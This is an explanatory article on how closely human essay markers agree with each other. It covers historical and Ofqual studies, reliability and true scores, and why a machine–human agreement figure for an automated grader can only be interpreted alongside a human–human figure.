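# Agreement between human essay markers as the benchmark for automated graders

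## Essay marks, markers and automated graders

In automated essay grading, a computer system marks students' written work. Researchers have built such systems since the 1960s, and some large examinations now use them. To test an automated grader, researchers usually run it on essays that people have already marked and report how closely its marks match the human ones.

A report might say that an AI agreed with teachers at 0.60. To judge that figure, a reader needs to know which statistic it is and how well the teachers agreed with each other. It could be the share of essays on which the AI and the teacher gave exactly the same mark, a correlation, or quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), an agreement statistic that corrects for chance. These can differ widely on the same essays. Agreement between teachers matters because trained people often give the same essay different marks. If two teachers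 working independently would also have reached 0.60 on these essays, the AI did about as well as a second teacher. If they would have reached 0.85, the AI did much worse than a second teacher would have.

### How a marker arrives at a mark

A marker, called a rater or scorer in American sources, is a person who gives a piece of work a mark. How much judgement this takes depends largely on the mark scheme (or rubric, in American usage), the written guidance for awarding marks. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper from England's exam regulator Ofqual, distinguishes three types. An objective scheme gives the single right answer. A points-based scheme lists things that each earn a mark if they appear in the student's answer. A levels-based scheme describes several standards of work, from weak to excellent, and the marker chooses the description that fits best.

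Short answers are easier to mark than essays. AQA's *The anatomy of a mark scheme* (2019), a guide from an English exam board, includes a two-mark computer science question about Unicode and ASCII, two systems for coding text characters. Students must give one advantage and one disadvantage of Unicode. The scheme lists acceptable answers for each, such as that Unicode can represent more characters but needs more storage space, and the marker looks for one item from each list. The marker needs some judgement when a student words a point oddly or makes a fair point that isn't listed, but is still deciding whether a point is present or absent.

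In a nine-mark question from AQA's A-level Media Studies paper, students analyse the cover of *Grazia* magazine using postmodern ideas such as hyperreality. Excellent work (level 3) earns 7 to 9 marks, satisfactory work (level 2) 4 to 6, and minimal work (level 1) 1 to 3. The marker reads and annotates the whole answer, then starts at the bottom level and moves up until the description matches the work. AQA tells markers to look at overall quality and not to find fault with small parts of the answer. An answer that is mostly level 2 with a little level 3 material stays in level 2 but gets a mark near the top of it. The marker decides the exact mark by comparing the answer with examples that the lead examiner has already marked. AQA also supplies a list of points that students might make, but students need not cover them all, and the marker must credit valid points that are not on the list.

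Two careful markers have a lot of room to differ here, and what one calls excellent, another may call merely satisfactory. Uneven answers are even harder to judge. Pearson (2018), which runs another exam board, gives the example of a student whose work reaches level 4 on one assessment objective (a skill the exam tests) but only level 2 on another, and advises placing the answer in level 3. This is a sensible compromise, but level 3 still covers a range of marks, and a marker who minds the weakness more could choose a lower mark in that range without breaking any rule.

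Williamson summarises research on how examiners mark. For tightly constrained answers, they mostly match, comparing the words in one spot with the right answer, or scan the response for a particular term. For extended writing, they have to evaluate a whole passage, weighing its structure, clarity, accuracy and logic. They also seem to rely on mental shortcuts and an internal sense of what each level looks like, so the written criteria only partly determine the mark.

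Levels-based marking can be holistic or analytic. In holistic marking, the marker gives one mark for the whole essay. The *Grazia* grid is holistic because each level combines analysis, use of theory and terminology in a single description. In analytic marking, the marker judges several aspects separately, such as argument, organisation and grammar, and a rule then combines the marks, often by adding them. Two essays may get the same analytic total, say 24 out of 40, one for strong ideas in poor prose and the other for weak ideas in good prose. Two markers can also give one essay the same total while disagreeing about every aspect of it, so anyone judging an automated grader should check whether a reported agreement figure refers to the totals or to the separate marks.

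### True score and reliability

When markers disagree about a multiple-choice answer, one of them is right. But Bramley (2007) points out in *Quantifying marker agreement* that no procedure exists for turning an essay into an absolutely correct number, though there can still be good reasons for a higher or lower mark. Exam boards therefore have senior examiners settle on a definitive mark, against which they check other markers. This mark carries authority but is still a judgement, so Williamson thinks it more appropriate to measure a marker's agreement with the senior examiner than the marker's "accuracy".

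Measurement specialists use a different idea, the true score. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, treat it as the average score a person would get over endless repetitions of the measurement. If very many comparable markers marked one essay independently and their marks averaged 12 out of 20, the essay's true score would be 12, and a marker who gave it 14 would have made an error of two marks. Lee and Harris rule out reading "true" as the correct answer that a perfect judge would find, so the name is unfortunate. If every marker in the pool favours long words, the true score includes that bias.

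The definition also depends on what we imagine repeating. Bramley describes a student who might ask whether they would have got a different result on another day, with other questions, or with another marker. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, similarly describes reliability as consistency across occasions, editions of the test, or raters. Comparisons between automated graders and markers normally hold the essay fixed and change only who or what marks it, so they don't show whether the student would have written a better essay on a different topic.

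Reliability here means the share of the variation in a set of marks that comes from differences between the essays rather than from the markers. It runs from 0 to 1. In a mixed class, the essays' true scores might have a variance of 16. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a typical essay in this class lies about four marks from the average. If the markers' errors add a variance of 4, or about two marks either way on a typical essay, the total variance is 20 and reliability is 16/20, or 0.8. If the same markers make errors of the same size in a class of students who all write about equally well, with true scores whose variance is only 4, reliability falls to 0.5, because half of the variation now comes from the markers' errors. For this reason, Bramley uses the word "reliability" only for sets of marks and not for a single marker.

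Those figures are also roughly the correlations between two such markers' marks if both marked the whole class. A correlation shows how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together. It is 1 when they do so perfectly and around 0 when there is no such pattern. Lee and Harris explain that, under the classical assumptions, reliability equals the correlation between two parallel measurements, which here means two interchangeable markers working independently. So the same two people's marks would correlate at about 0.8 in the mixed class and 0.5 in the even one. An AI whose marks correlated at 0.60 with one of theirs would look poor compared with 0.8 but rather good compared with 0.5.

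### Same mark or same order

Correlation has a blind spot, which a few invented marks make plain. Three markers mark the same five essays out of 20.

| Essay | Marker A | Marker B | Marker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 18 | 14 |

B gives every essay two marks more than A. They never give the same mark, but their correlation is 1 because they put the essays in the same order with the same gaps between marks. C gives the same mark as A on three of the five essays but reverses the best two, and their correlation is 0.9. A therefore has a stronger association with B, meaning that the two order the essays more alike, but stronger agreement with C, meaning that the two more often give the same mark.

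Which of these matters depends on how the marks are used. If a college wants the two best students, B's generosity does no harm as long as B marks everyone. If the pass mark is 13, B's generosity changes the result, because A passes two students and B passes three. If A and B each mark half the class, students in B's half gain two marks by luck.

Bramley lists several ways in which markers differ. One is severity, the usual term for a steady tendency to mark lower or higher than others. Markers may also have different ideas of what makes one essay better than another. They may use the scale differently, with one bunching marks in the middle and another spreading them out. Any marker is also somewhat inconsistent, and might give the same essay a different mark a week later. No single number measures all these differences. Correlation does not measure severity, and a count of identical marks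 does not distinguish a marker who is always one mark out from one who is always six marks out.

### Reliability and validity

Suppose a school gives essays one mark for every fifty words. Any two people who count carefully will give the same mark, so the marks are almost perfectly reliable. But they lack validity, meaning they don't measure what they should, because a word count is useless as a measure of argument.

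ETS, the American organisation that runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), considers an assessment valid for a particular purpose if the conclusions people draw from its scores, such as that a student can write analytically, are appropriate and supported by evidence. The same mark can therefore be valid for one use and not another. For example, a mark for grammar and fluency might be a fair basis for placing someone in an English class but a bad one for deciding whether they understand the causes of the First World War.

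Lee and Harris note that bias can lower validity without affecting reliability. If markers share a bias towards neat handwriting, for example, they will agree about which essays are good, so reliability will be high, but students with untidy handwriting will lose marks for something the exam was never supposed to test. High reliability therefore does not guarantee validity, but very low reliability rules it out, because marks that mostly reflect who did the marking cannot be a good measure of anything about the essays.

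### Three kinds of automated grader

The oldest automated graders are feature-based programs. Ellis Page argued in 1966 that computers could mark essays, and in 1968 he published work with a program called Project Essay Grade. These programs measure properties of the text, such as the number of words or subordinate clauses, and combine them using weights chosen to match human marks on a sample of essays as closely as possible. Later developers trained neural networks on marked essays without choosing the properties themselves. They often fine-tune an existing language model, such as Google's BERT, which means training it further on essays with human marks. More recently, people have begun to use general language models, like those behind ChatGPT, without this training. The user gives the model the mark scheme and the essay, perhaps with a few marked examples, and prompts it for a mark.

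An expert can trace how a simple feature-based program arrived at its mark, but this is very hard with a neural network, whether it was trained for the task or only prompted. A feature-based program also gives the same essay the same mark every time. A prompted language model may not, and Williamson warns that its marks can vary even with settings meant to keep its output fixed. Prompting is attractive because it avoids building a new system for each question. Exam boards in England write new questions for every sitting and almost never try them out beforehand, so they rarely have marked answers to train a system on.

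Automated scoring is well established in the GRE and the Test of English as a Foreign Language, but Williamson cautions that in most research on automated scoring, "essay" means a piece of about 300 words, which markers judge more for the quality of the writing than for its content. A history essay in a school-leaving exam is different. It is also usually handwritten, so software must first convert it to digital text. Some newer handwriting tools "correct" apparent mistakes, so the automated grader can end up scoring a slightly different text from the one the marker reads.

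Developers of feature-based programs and trained models use human marks as training material, adjusting the system until its marks resemble the markers'. Human marks are also the usual benchmark for evaluating both these systems and prompted models. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* argues that good human marks are necessary both for improving a machine's marks and for evaluating them.

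Flaws in human marks have different effects when the marks are used to train an automated grader and when they are used to test it. If the markers all overrate long essays, a system trained on their marks will tend to do the same, and the shared bias will count as agreement when the system is tested against marks from the same people. Random error in the test marks lowers the system's measured agreement. Even an automated grader that gave every essay its true score would often disagree with a single teacher, because the teacher's marks stray from the true score.

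## How much human markers differ on the same essay

### The early experiments

Researchers have measured how far examiners' marks stray from the true score since the 1880s. The economist Francis Edgeworth, in *Problems in Probabilities* (1890), drew on a paper of 1888 and its sequel to ask how often candidates owe their success to having one examiner rather than another equally competent one. His largest data set came from two examiners who had both marked the same 400 pieces of English composition. The root-mean-square difference between their marks was 67, and the average mark was 227. One examiner gave about 20 marks more than the other on average. Edgeworth removed this constant gap because it doesn't change the order of the candidates, which left a difference of 64 marks, or 28% of the average mark.

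This gap reflects the errors of two examiners, so it is larger than the typical error of either one. If both examiners were equally erratic and their errors were unrelated, each strayed from the true score by about 64/√2, or 45 marks, which is 20% of the average mark. Edgeworth calculated the same kind of gap for other subjects and found 15% for geometry and history at a high school, 21% for philosophy at Oxford and 25% for Greek and Latin composition at Cambridge. He also found 20% using 28 examiners' marks for a single piece of Latin prose.

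Edgeworth treated differences between marks like errors of measurement, and he tested the comparison with guessing games. He asked 96 people to guess his weight, and their average guess was exactly right, at 10 stone 11 pounds (68 kg). He also asked 80 people how many five-pound notes weigh as much as a sovereign, a gold coin. The answer is 6, but about half of them guessed more than 50. Averaging worked for his weight because people erred in both directions, but it failed for the banknotes because most people guessed too high. An essay's true mark can't be measured independently, so we can't tell whether its markers erred in both directions or mostly in one.

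The Americans Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott ran the most famous experiment in 1912. They sent copies of two high-school English papers to 200 teachers and analysed 142 responses. Brimi (2011) reports in *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* that the marks, out of 100, varied by 37 points for one paper and 44 for the other. Twenty-two of the teachers failed a paper that the student's own teacher had passed. The pass mark was 70 in some of the teachers' schools and 75 in others, but this made little difference to the marks they gave.

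These ranges are not very informative, because a range depends only on the two most extreme markers and tends to grow as more people take part. Half of the 142 marks for one of the papers fell between 75 and 85, so most pairs of teachers differed by much less than the full range. They could still easily disagree by a whole letter grade.

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers sort the same 300 papers by college freshmen into nine grades. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. One unusual reader among the 53 could add a grade to a paper's count, so the median correlation between two readers is a better measure of agreement. It was 0.31, which means that, under the assumptions of classical test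 theory, less than a third of the variation in one reader's grades came from differences between papers that another reader would also have recognised.

The agreement of 0.31 between essay markers reported by Diederich and colleagues is closer to a floor than to the normal level. They deliberately didn't tell readers what to look for, because they wanted to find out how educated people judge writing without guidance. Most of the readers were not English teachers. The figure is a fair comparison for an automated grader only if the human markers it is compared with also had no guidance.

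### How England's exam boards check examiners

Modern exam boards give their examiners a lot of guidance and check their work during marking. In England, many examiners mark scanned answers on a screen, often one question at a time. Before marking begins, senior examiners choose some real answers and settle on a definitive mark for each. Boards mix these answers, called seeds, into each examiner's ordinary work, typically at a rate of about one in twenty. The examiner doesn't know which answers are seeds. If the examiner's mark is within a set tolerance of the definitive mark, the examiner carries on. Otherwise the board may offer guidance, retrain the examiner or stop them from marking. Either way, the student who wrote the answer gets the definitive mark.

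*Marking consistency metrics*, a 2018 study for Ofqual by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, used 16.4 million marking events from these checks in summer 2017. Each event pairs an examiner's mark with a second mark for the same answer. About 16.2 million events came from seeds. The other 198,000 came from double marking, mostly of longer answers, in which two examiners marked the same answer blind. The data covered 453 exam papers for GCSEs, which students usually take at 16, and for AS and A levels, which they take at 17 and 18.

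The researchers then estimated the probability that a student receives the definitive grade, which is the grade they would get if every answer received its definitive mark. For each question, they calculated the average gap between examiners' marks and definitive marks, and the standard deviation of that gap, which measures how widely it varies. They added the variances (the squared standard deviations) of all the questions to get the spread for a whole qualification, and used a bell curve to work out how often errors of that size would move a student across a grade boundary. They then averaged the result over the marks that students had received.

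Among the 86 qualifications with complete data, the probability of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The probability of receiving either that grade or one next to it was above 0.95 for every qualification.

These figures depend on the width of the grades and the number of papers, as well as on the quality of marking. Suppose that marking errors on a qualification have a standard deviation of 4 marks and that a student's definitive mark is in the middle of a grade. With the same quality of marking, the student has a 68% chance of receiving that grade if it is 8 marks wide and a 95% chance if it is 16 marks wide. Having more papers also makes grades more reliable, because errors on different papers partly cancel out. If a qualification consists of three 100-mark papers, each with a standard deviation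 of 4 marks, the total has a standard deviation of about 7 marks out of 300, which is 2.3% of the marks available instead of 4%. A grade for a whole qualification is therefore more dependable than a mark for a single essay, and the 0.96 and 0.52 cannot serve as a human baseline for an AI that marks one essay at a time.

### Why the comparison is with a senior examiner

Ofqual's study mostly compares examiners with a senior examiner rather than with each other, because the exam boards collected the data for quality control. The boards need many examiners to apply one standard, and the senior examiner's mark defines that standard. Most answers are also marked only once, so there is usually no second ordinary examiner's mark to compare.

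Comparing examiners with a definitive mark makes sense for an exam board, but it doesn't measure how often two ordinary examiners would agree. Suppose the definitive mark had no error and each examiner's errors were independent, with a variance of 16. The difference between an examiner's mark and the definitive mark would also have a variance of 16, but the difference between two examiners' marks would have a variance of 32. Examiners would therefore appear to agree more closely with the senior examiner than with each other. If the senior examiner has unusual tastes, examiners can instead agree more closely with each other. Rhead and colleagues acknowledge that the definitive mark may be wrong when most examiners give a seed a different mark.

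An essay may also have several legitimate marks. One examiner might give the *Grazia* answer 6 out of 9, at the top of "satisfactory", and another 7, at the bottom of "excellent", and both could defend their choice from the mark scheme. The boards' systems store only one definitive mark, so Rhead and colleagues had to count every other mark as a disagreement. They call this measure relatively stringent and expect the probabilities would be somewhat higher if other legitimate marks counted too. A probability of 0.52 therefore doesn't mean that 48% of students got the wrong grade.

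An essay can have more than one legitimate mark, but people could use this idea to excuse almost any disagreement. Marks of 6 and 7 are plausibly both defensible for the same essay, but 3 and 7 probably are not. Finding out how much disagreement is legitimate would require senior examiners to write down the marks they would accept before seeing anyone else's.

### Eight examiners and the same hundred scripts

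Examiners may agree more about seeds than about ordinary answers. A seed should have a fairly clear result under the mark scheme, so senior examiners rarely choose answers that are very hard to mark. Some examiners may also remember the mark for a seed they have seen before.

Ofqual ran a separate experiment that avoids the first problem. Holmes, Morin and colleagues, in *Marking consistency studies*, recruited a team of up to eight markers for each of 23 exam papers, all of whom had marked that paper in 2016 or 2017. A team usually consisted of the principal examiner, who is in charge of marking the paper, two team leaders and five assistant examiners. The markers practised on the original training scripts and discussed any problems with the principal examiner. Then everyone on the team marked the same 100 complete scripts.

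The researchers compared each examiner's total for a script with the principal examiner's total. The differences had a standard deviation of about 2% of the marks available on the three GCSE mathematics papers, between 6% and 12% on GCSE English language papers, and between 10% and 15% on AS history papers. If the differences on a history paper out of 100 had a standard deviation of 15 marks, roughly one script in three would receive a total more than 15 marks away from the principal examiner's, even after allowing for any general leniency or severity in the group.

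Examiners as a group could also differ from the principal examiner by a large margin. On one AS history paper, their marks averaged 11% of the available marks above the principal examiner's, and on one GCSE English literature paper they averaged 6% below. Part of the difference may have come from the principal examiners. The experiment took place about eight months after the original marking, and Holmes and colleagues could not rule out that the principal examiners' own standards had changed.

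The team also compared each examiner with the median mark of the whole group. For the AQA history paper, this reduced the standard deviation from 14.8% to 10.2%. Part of the reduction is arithmetic, because the median lies in the middle of the group and each examiner's own mark helps determine it. Still, anyone who wanted a single human figure for this paper would have to choose between these two, and the higher is about 45% larger than the lower.

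The figures may also make the examiners look more consistent than they are, because the researchers excluded all 24 people whose marking the principal examiner rated as problematic, 21 of them from English papers. On the other hand, the examiners knew that no student's grade depended on their work and that nobody would stop them for marking badly, so they may have taken less care than usual. For the papers that appear in both Ofqual studies, the average standard deviation was 7.1% in the experiment and 5.2% in the seed data. The figure for ordinary marking probably lies between the two. Both methods put the papers in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.94, so the large differences between subjects are very unlikely to result from the choice of method.

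### Other large tests

For large tests with trained markers, researchers often report exact agreement, the share of essays to which two markers give the same mark. Rhead and colleagues reviewed international studies of work marked out of six and found exact agreement of 46% to 75%, and agreement to within one mark of 87% to 98%. Figures for examiners in England marking six-mark questions were mostly in the same exact-agreement range and hardly changed between 2013 and 2017, although geography was near the bottom.

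High within-one-mark figures are easy to reach on a short scale. Two people who ignored the essays and each picked 2, 3 or 4 at random would agree exactly 33% of the time and be within one mark of each other 78% of the time. A within-one-mark figure of 90% is only 12 percentage points higher than that.

### Why markers disagree

Starch also tested four possible sources of the disagreement, according to *What We Know About Grading*, a review of research on grades. Differences between schools' standards had no influence, and differences between individual teachers' standards had some. The two larger sources were that teachers valued different things in a paper and that they could not reliably tell apart papers of nearly equal merit.

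Differences in what markers value go deeper than the wording of a mark scheme. Diederich and colleagues found five "schools of thought" among their 53 readers, groups whose members graded alike in ways that general agreement about quality could not explain. An earlier study by Torgerson and Green (1950), *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, found three such groups among 20 readers of 38 essays, but the groups were weak and may have arisen by chance. Both studies also found substantial agreement about which essays were better. As an example of differing values, Brimi reports that several teachers took marks off an essay for delaying its thesis, a technique Brimi considers sensible for a controversial topic. One teacher saw the use of "you" as a main reason to fail the essay.

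Differences in severity between markers are easier to see. In the 1930s Sir Philip Hartog organised a large inquiry into British examinations. The Spectator (1936) reported that when several examiners marked the same history scripts, one gave every script a beta or better, while two gave every script a beta or worse. On average, two examiners' marks for the same candidate differed by a whole degree class. If a marker's severity is constant, a simple adjustment can correct the marks, but it may go unnoticed if each student has only one marker.

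Some markers also bunch their marks in the middle. This is safe, because a middling mark is never very far from anyone else's, but it hides real differences between essays, so the best students lose marks and the weakest gain them. In 1915 Starch tried making teachers spread their marks out by sorting essays into five categories with roughly fixed numbers in each. Average variability between teachers fell from 4.2 points out of 100 to 2.8. One teacher had given the best essay 85 and objected to calling it excellent, although its average mark was 92.9. Forcing a distribution removes differences in both severity and spread, but it is unfair to a class that is unusually good or bad.

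The halo effect, so called since Thorndike's *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), is a tendency to let one impression influence every other judgement. A marker who enjoys a fluent opening paragraph might be too generous about the argument that follows. Two markers can then disagree if different things impress them, or agree for a bad reason if the same opening impresses them both. Gardiner (2004), in *The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions and Final Assessments*, describes a long-standing criticism of holistic marking, that markers read hastily and settle on a mark from their first impression.

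Markers also disagree with themselves. In another part of the Hartog inquiry, 14 experienced examiners marked 15 school scripts, then re-marked them 12 to 19 months later. According to the United Press Association's 1935 news report *Chance of Pass*, they changed their verdict of fail, pass or credit in 92 of 210 cases (44%). The design made changes likely because the organisers had chosen scripts that all had the same moderate mark, so there were no obvious failures or brilliant scripts to make the decision easy.

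Some of this inconsistency is drift, a gradual change in a marker's standard over hours or months. The order of the essays may matter too, since a decent essay can look poor straight after a brilliant one. Holmes and colleagues gave each examiner the scripts in a different random order so that these effects would not always fall on the same scripts. Other disagreements come from mistakes, such as adding up marks wrongly or overlooking an answer that continues on a later page. The researchers avoided scripts with extra pages where they could, partly because examiners were more likely to mis-mark them.

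### What training changes

None of these studies tested the same markers before and after training, so the evidence about its effects is indirect. Brimi's experiment gives reason to doubt that training brings markers closer together. In one American school district, 73 teachers marked the same essay out of 100 after at least 18 hours of training in a system for judging writing on traits such as ideas, organisation and word choice. Ten teachers gave the essay an A and six failed it. Their marks ran from 50 to 96, a slightly wider range than Starch and Elliott had found among teachers with no common training.

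However, Brimi asked each teacher to decide how many points each trait was worth, so the teachers used the same criteria without a common scale. The essay also argued that abortion should be illegal, and some teachers may have marked the opinion rather than the writing. The experiment is good evidence that learning a list of criteria is not enough to make markers agree. It doesn't show that training fails when markers share a detailed mark scheme and practise on the same marked examples.

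Ofqual's examiners had both, and they still differed in severity. Team leaders are more experienced, and boards select them partly for the quality of their marking, but on average they were as lenient as the assistant examiners. Both groups' marks averaged 2.0% of the available marks above the principal examiner's. On individual scripts, team leaders were only slightly closer to the principal examiner, with an average gap of 6.6% against 7.4% for assistant examiners.

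The type of task seems to matter more than the marker's experience. Edgeworth mentions a teacher, Mrs Bryant, who marked forty geometry papers twice, some weeks apart. Even after correction for a change of scale, her two sets of marks differed by 12% of the average mark. Modern GCSE mathematics examiners come much closer to another person's marks than she came to her own. The two measures are not quite the same, but the gap is big enough to suggest that a good points-based mark scheme removes a lot of disagreement, though nobody has managed to write one for history essays without giving up much of what the essays are meant to test.

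Training probably helps most when markers value different things or misread the mark scheme, provided that it includes shared examples. Much of the difference in severity between markers remains afterwards. Training happens before markers' standards begin to drift, so detecting drift requires checks during marking, such as seeds (essays with an already agreed mark). Training can also make markers converge on one of several legitimate marks, which raises agreement without making the marks more correct.

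The table collects figures from these studies. Most rows use different statistics, and those that share one differ in the work marked, the markers or the guidance, so the rows can't be ranked from best to worst.

| Work | Markers and guidance | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 English compositions | Two examiners | Typical gap between markers, without constant severity | 28% of the average mark | Edgeworth |
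| Two school English papers | 142 teachers, no shared criteria | Range of marks out of 100 | 37 and 44 points | Starch and Elliott |
| 300 college papers | 53 readers from six fields, no guidance | Median correlation | 0.31 | Diederich and colleagues |
| One school essay | 73 teachers, shared criteria but no shared scale | Range of marks out of 100 | 46 points | Brimi |
| Work marked out of six | Markers in several international studies | Exact agreement | 46% to 75% | Rhead and colleagues |
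| GCSE mathematics papers | Trained examiners | Standard deviation of gap from principal examiner | About 2% of available marks | Holmes and colleagues |
| GCSE English language papers | Trained examiners | Same | 6% to 12% | Holmes and colleagues |
| AS history papers | Trained examiners | Same | 10% to 15% | Holmes and colleagues |

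## Why a machine–human figure cannot be read without a human–human figure

When a machine–human correlation is low, the automated grader may be poor, the human markers may have been inconsistent, or both. Readers cannot tell which from that figure alone.

### One equation with two unknowns

In classical test theory, a marker's mark is the essay's true score plus an error. The errors average zero over many essays and are unrelated to the true scores. Suppose they are also unrelated to the automated grader's marks, so that it is no more likely to be generous to an essay when the marker happens to have been generous too. (If the two do share errors, the correlation between their marks will be higher than the formula below predicts.)

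The correlation between two sets of marks is their covariance, which measures how far they move together, divided by the product of their standard deviations. A marker's random errors are as likely to raise the covariance with the automated grader's marks as to lower it, so on average they leave it unchanged. But they increase the standard deviation of the marker's marks, so the correlation shrinks.

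In the earlier example of a class whose students all write about equally well, the true scores and the marker's errors each have a variance of 4, and reliability is 0.5. The errors raise the standard deviation of the marks from 2 to 2.83. Any correlation with the marker's marks is therefore 2/2.83, or 0.71, times what it would be with the true scores, and 0.71 is the square root of 0.5. The general rule is:

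machine–human correlation = machine–true correlation × √reliability

Random error in human marks makes the machine–human correlation lower than the machine–true correlation, which is the correlation between the automated grader's marks and the essays' true scores. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation, and Charles Spearman published a correction for it in 1904. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) gives the corrected value as the machine–human correlation divided by the square root of the correlation between two human markers. The human–human correlation can stand in for the reliability of the human marks because the two are equal when the markers are interchangeable.

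A tester who has only the machine–human correlation does not know either number on the right side of the equation, the machine–true correlation or the reliability of the human marks. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.60. If reliability is 0.50, the machine–true correlation is 0.60/√0.50, or 0.85. A single human marker would correlate with the true scores at √0.50, or 0.71, so the automated grader is better than one marker. If reliability is 0.90, the same 0.60 implies a machine–true correlation of only 0.63, while a single marker would reach 0.95. The table gives other values.

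| Reliability (human–human correlation) | Automated grader's correlation with true scores | One marker's correlation with true scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

The table starts at 0.36 because a lower reliability would require a machine–true correlation above 1, which is impossible. If the assumptions hold, the observed 0.60 means that the automated grader's marks correlate with the true scores at 0.60 or more, so the grader could be anything from mediocre to perfect.

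Nobody can observe true scores directly, so Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) used simulated data in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*. They generated true scores from 1 to 6 for 10,000 responses, then added random errors to simulate the marks of 200 human markers and 25 automated graders. They compared one good automated grader, whose marks correlated with the true scores at about 0.91, with the average mark of two human markers. When the human markers correlated with each other at only 0.40, the machine–human correlation was 0.69. When they correlated at 0.80, it was 0.86, although the automated grader's marks were identical in both cases. A buyer who saw these two machine–human figures in separate reports, without the human–human figures, would probably think they described two products, one much better than the other.

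The simulation also provides a check on the formula. Five groups of automated graders had average correlations with the true scores of 0.71, 0.79, 0.86, 0.91 and 1.00. Their correlations with single markers, who correlated with each other at 0.65, were 0.57, 0.64, 0.69, 0.74 and 0.80. Multiplying each group's correlation with the true scores by √0.65 gives its correlation with single markers to within 0.01.

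### How an automated grader can exceed human–human agreement

At a reliability of 0.60, the automated grader in the table is exactly as good as one marker, and the observed correlation is also 0.60. One marker's marks correlate with the true scores at √reliability. If an automated grader does equally well, its correlation with a marker is √reliability × √reliability, which equals the reliability and therefore the correlation between two markers. So an automated grader matches a single marker when the machine–human and human–human correlations are equal. If the machine–human correlation is higher, the automated grader's marks follow the true scores more closely than one marker's do.

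An automated grader's correlation with a human marker can't exceed the square root of the reliability (the correlation between two human markers), because its correlation with the true scores can't exceed 1. This limit is always higher than the human–human correlation, since the square root of a number between 0 and 1 is larger than the number itself. If two markers correlate at 0.50, a perfect automated grader would correlate with either of them at 0.71.

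An automated grader could agree with teachers more closely than they agree with each other. Two teachers' scores can differ because of errors by either one, whereas a teacher's scores differ from a perfect automated grader's only because of the teacher's own errors.

Casabianca and colleagues give a real example from an English test for schoolchildren. On a picture-description task worth up to two marks, two human markers' scores correlated at 0.82. The automated scores had an estimated correlation of 0.99 with the true scores, which by the formula gives a correlation of about 0.90 with a single human marker. This task is much easier to mark than an essay, so the example shows that an automated grader can exceed human–human agreement, but not that it usually does.

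In many datasets, the official mark is the average of two markers' marks, which complicates the comparison. Averaging cancels some of the error, so the official mark is more reliable than either marker's own. If one marker's reliability is 0.50, the average of two has a reliability of 0.67, and the ceiling on the machine–human figure rises from 0.71 to 0.82. An automated grader only as good as one marker would then score √(0.50 × 0.67), or 0.58, against the average. A tester who compared this with the human–human figure of 0.50 would wrongly conclude that the grader was better than a person.

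*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) calculates both levels for two public datasets, using QWK instead of correlation. QWK is close to the correlation when two sets of marks have the same average and spread, and is lower otherwise. One dataset, ELLIPSE, contains essays by learners of English, with separate marks for six traits such as grammar and vocabulary. Its average figures are very close to those in the example above. Human–human QWK was 0.50, an automated grader as good as one marker would get 0.58, and the ceiling was 0.82. A standard model built on BERT got 0.54, which is above the human–human figure normally used for comparison but slightly below 0.58, the correct benchmark for matching a single marker.

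In the other dataset, ASAP, which has eight essay questions, the average human–human QWK was 0.75, the level for one marker was 0.81 and the ceiling was 0.93. The BERT model got 0.75, which is below the level for one marker even though it equals the human–human average. A stronger model, NPCR, got 0.82, but its narrow lead over a single marker may not mean much because its developers seem to have used slightly different official marks for some questions. Uto also warns that if markers share biases, averaging removes less error than the theory assumes and the real ceiling may be lower.

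### Why the best essays seem under-marked

Errors in the human marks also create a misleading pattern in the automated grader's apparent mistakes. Suppose an automated grader gives every essay its true score. Two of the four essays below have a true score of 10 and two have 14. The human marker is two marks too harsh on one essay of each pair and two marks too generous on the other.

| Essay | True score and automated mark | Marker's error | Marker's mark | Automated mark minus marker's mark |
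|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 8 | +2 |
| 2 | 10 | +2 | 12 | −2 |
| 3 | 14 | −2 | 12 | +2 |
| 4 | 14 | +2 | 16 | −2 |

The automated grader made no mistakes, but to a tester who sees only the two sets of marks, it will seem to avoid the ends of the scale. It gave two marks more than the human did to the essay with the lowest human mark, and two fewer to the essay with the highest. On the two essays in the middle, its marks matched the human marks on average.

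This happens because the tester has sorted the essays by their human marks, which include marking error. An essay with a very high mark is probably good, but it probably also had a generous marker, so its true score is lower than its mark on average. For essays with very low marks, the true score is higher than the mark on average.

The reliability of the human marks determines the size of the effect. If the tester plots the automated marks against the human marks and fits a straight line, the slope is the covariance of the two sets divided by the variance of the human marks. For an automated grader that returns true scores, the covariance equals the variance of the true scores, so the slope equals the reliability. In the table, the human marks rise by 8 from the worst essay to the best and the automated marks rise by 4, so the slope is 0.5. The slope would be 1, as people tend to expect,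 only if the human markers were perfectly reliable.

A second human marker would show the same pattern. If A gives an essay 16 in this class, an equally good marker B will give it 14 on average, and B's marks plotted against A's will also have a slope of 0.5. The fair test is therefore whether the automated grader's slope is lower than a second marker's on the same essays. Without that check, a university might try to correct the pattern by stretching the automated marks until they were as spread out as the human ones. For the automated grader in the table, this would move every mark away from the true score.

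Reports of this pattern are common. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* describes a study in which AI models tended to give weaker essays higher marks than people did, and stronger essays lower marks. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, found slopes of 0.25 to 0.30 for three language models on British psychology coursework and exams. Deborah Talmi, who leads the project, told the University of Cambridge news service that relying heavily on AI would produce grading that "underestimates brilliance".

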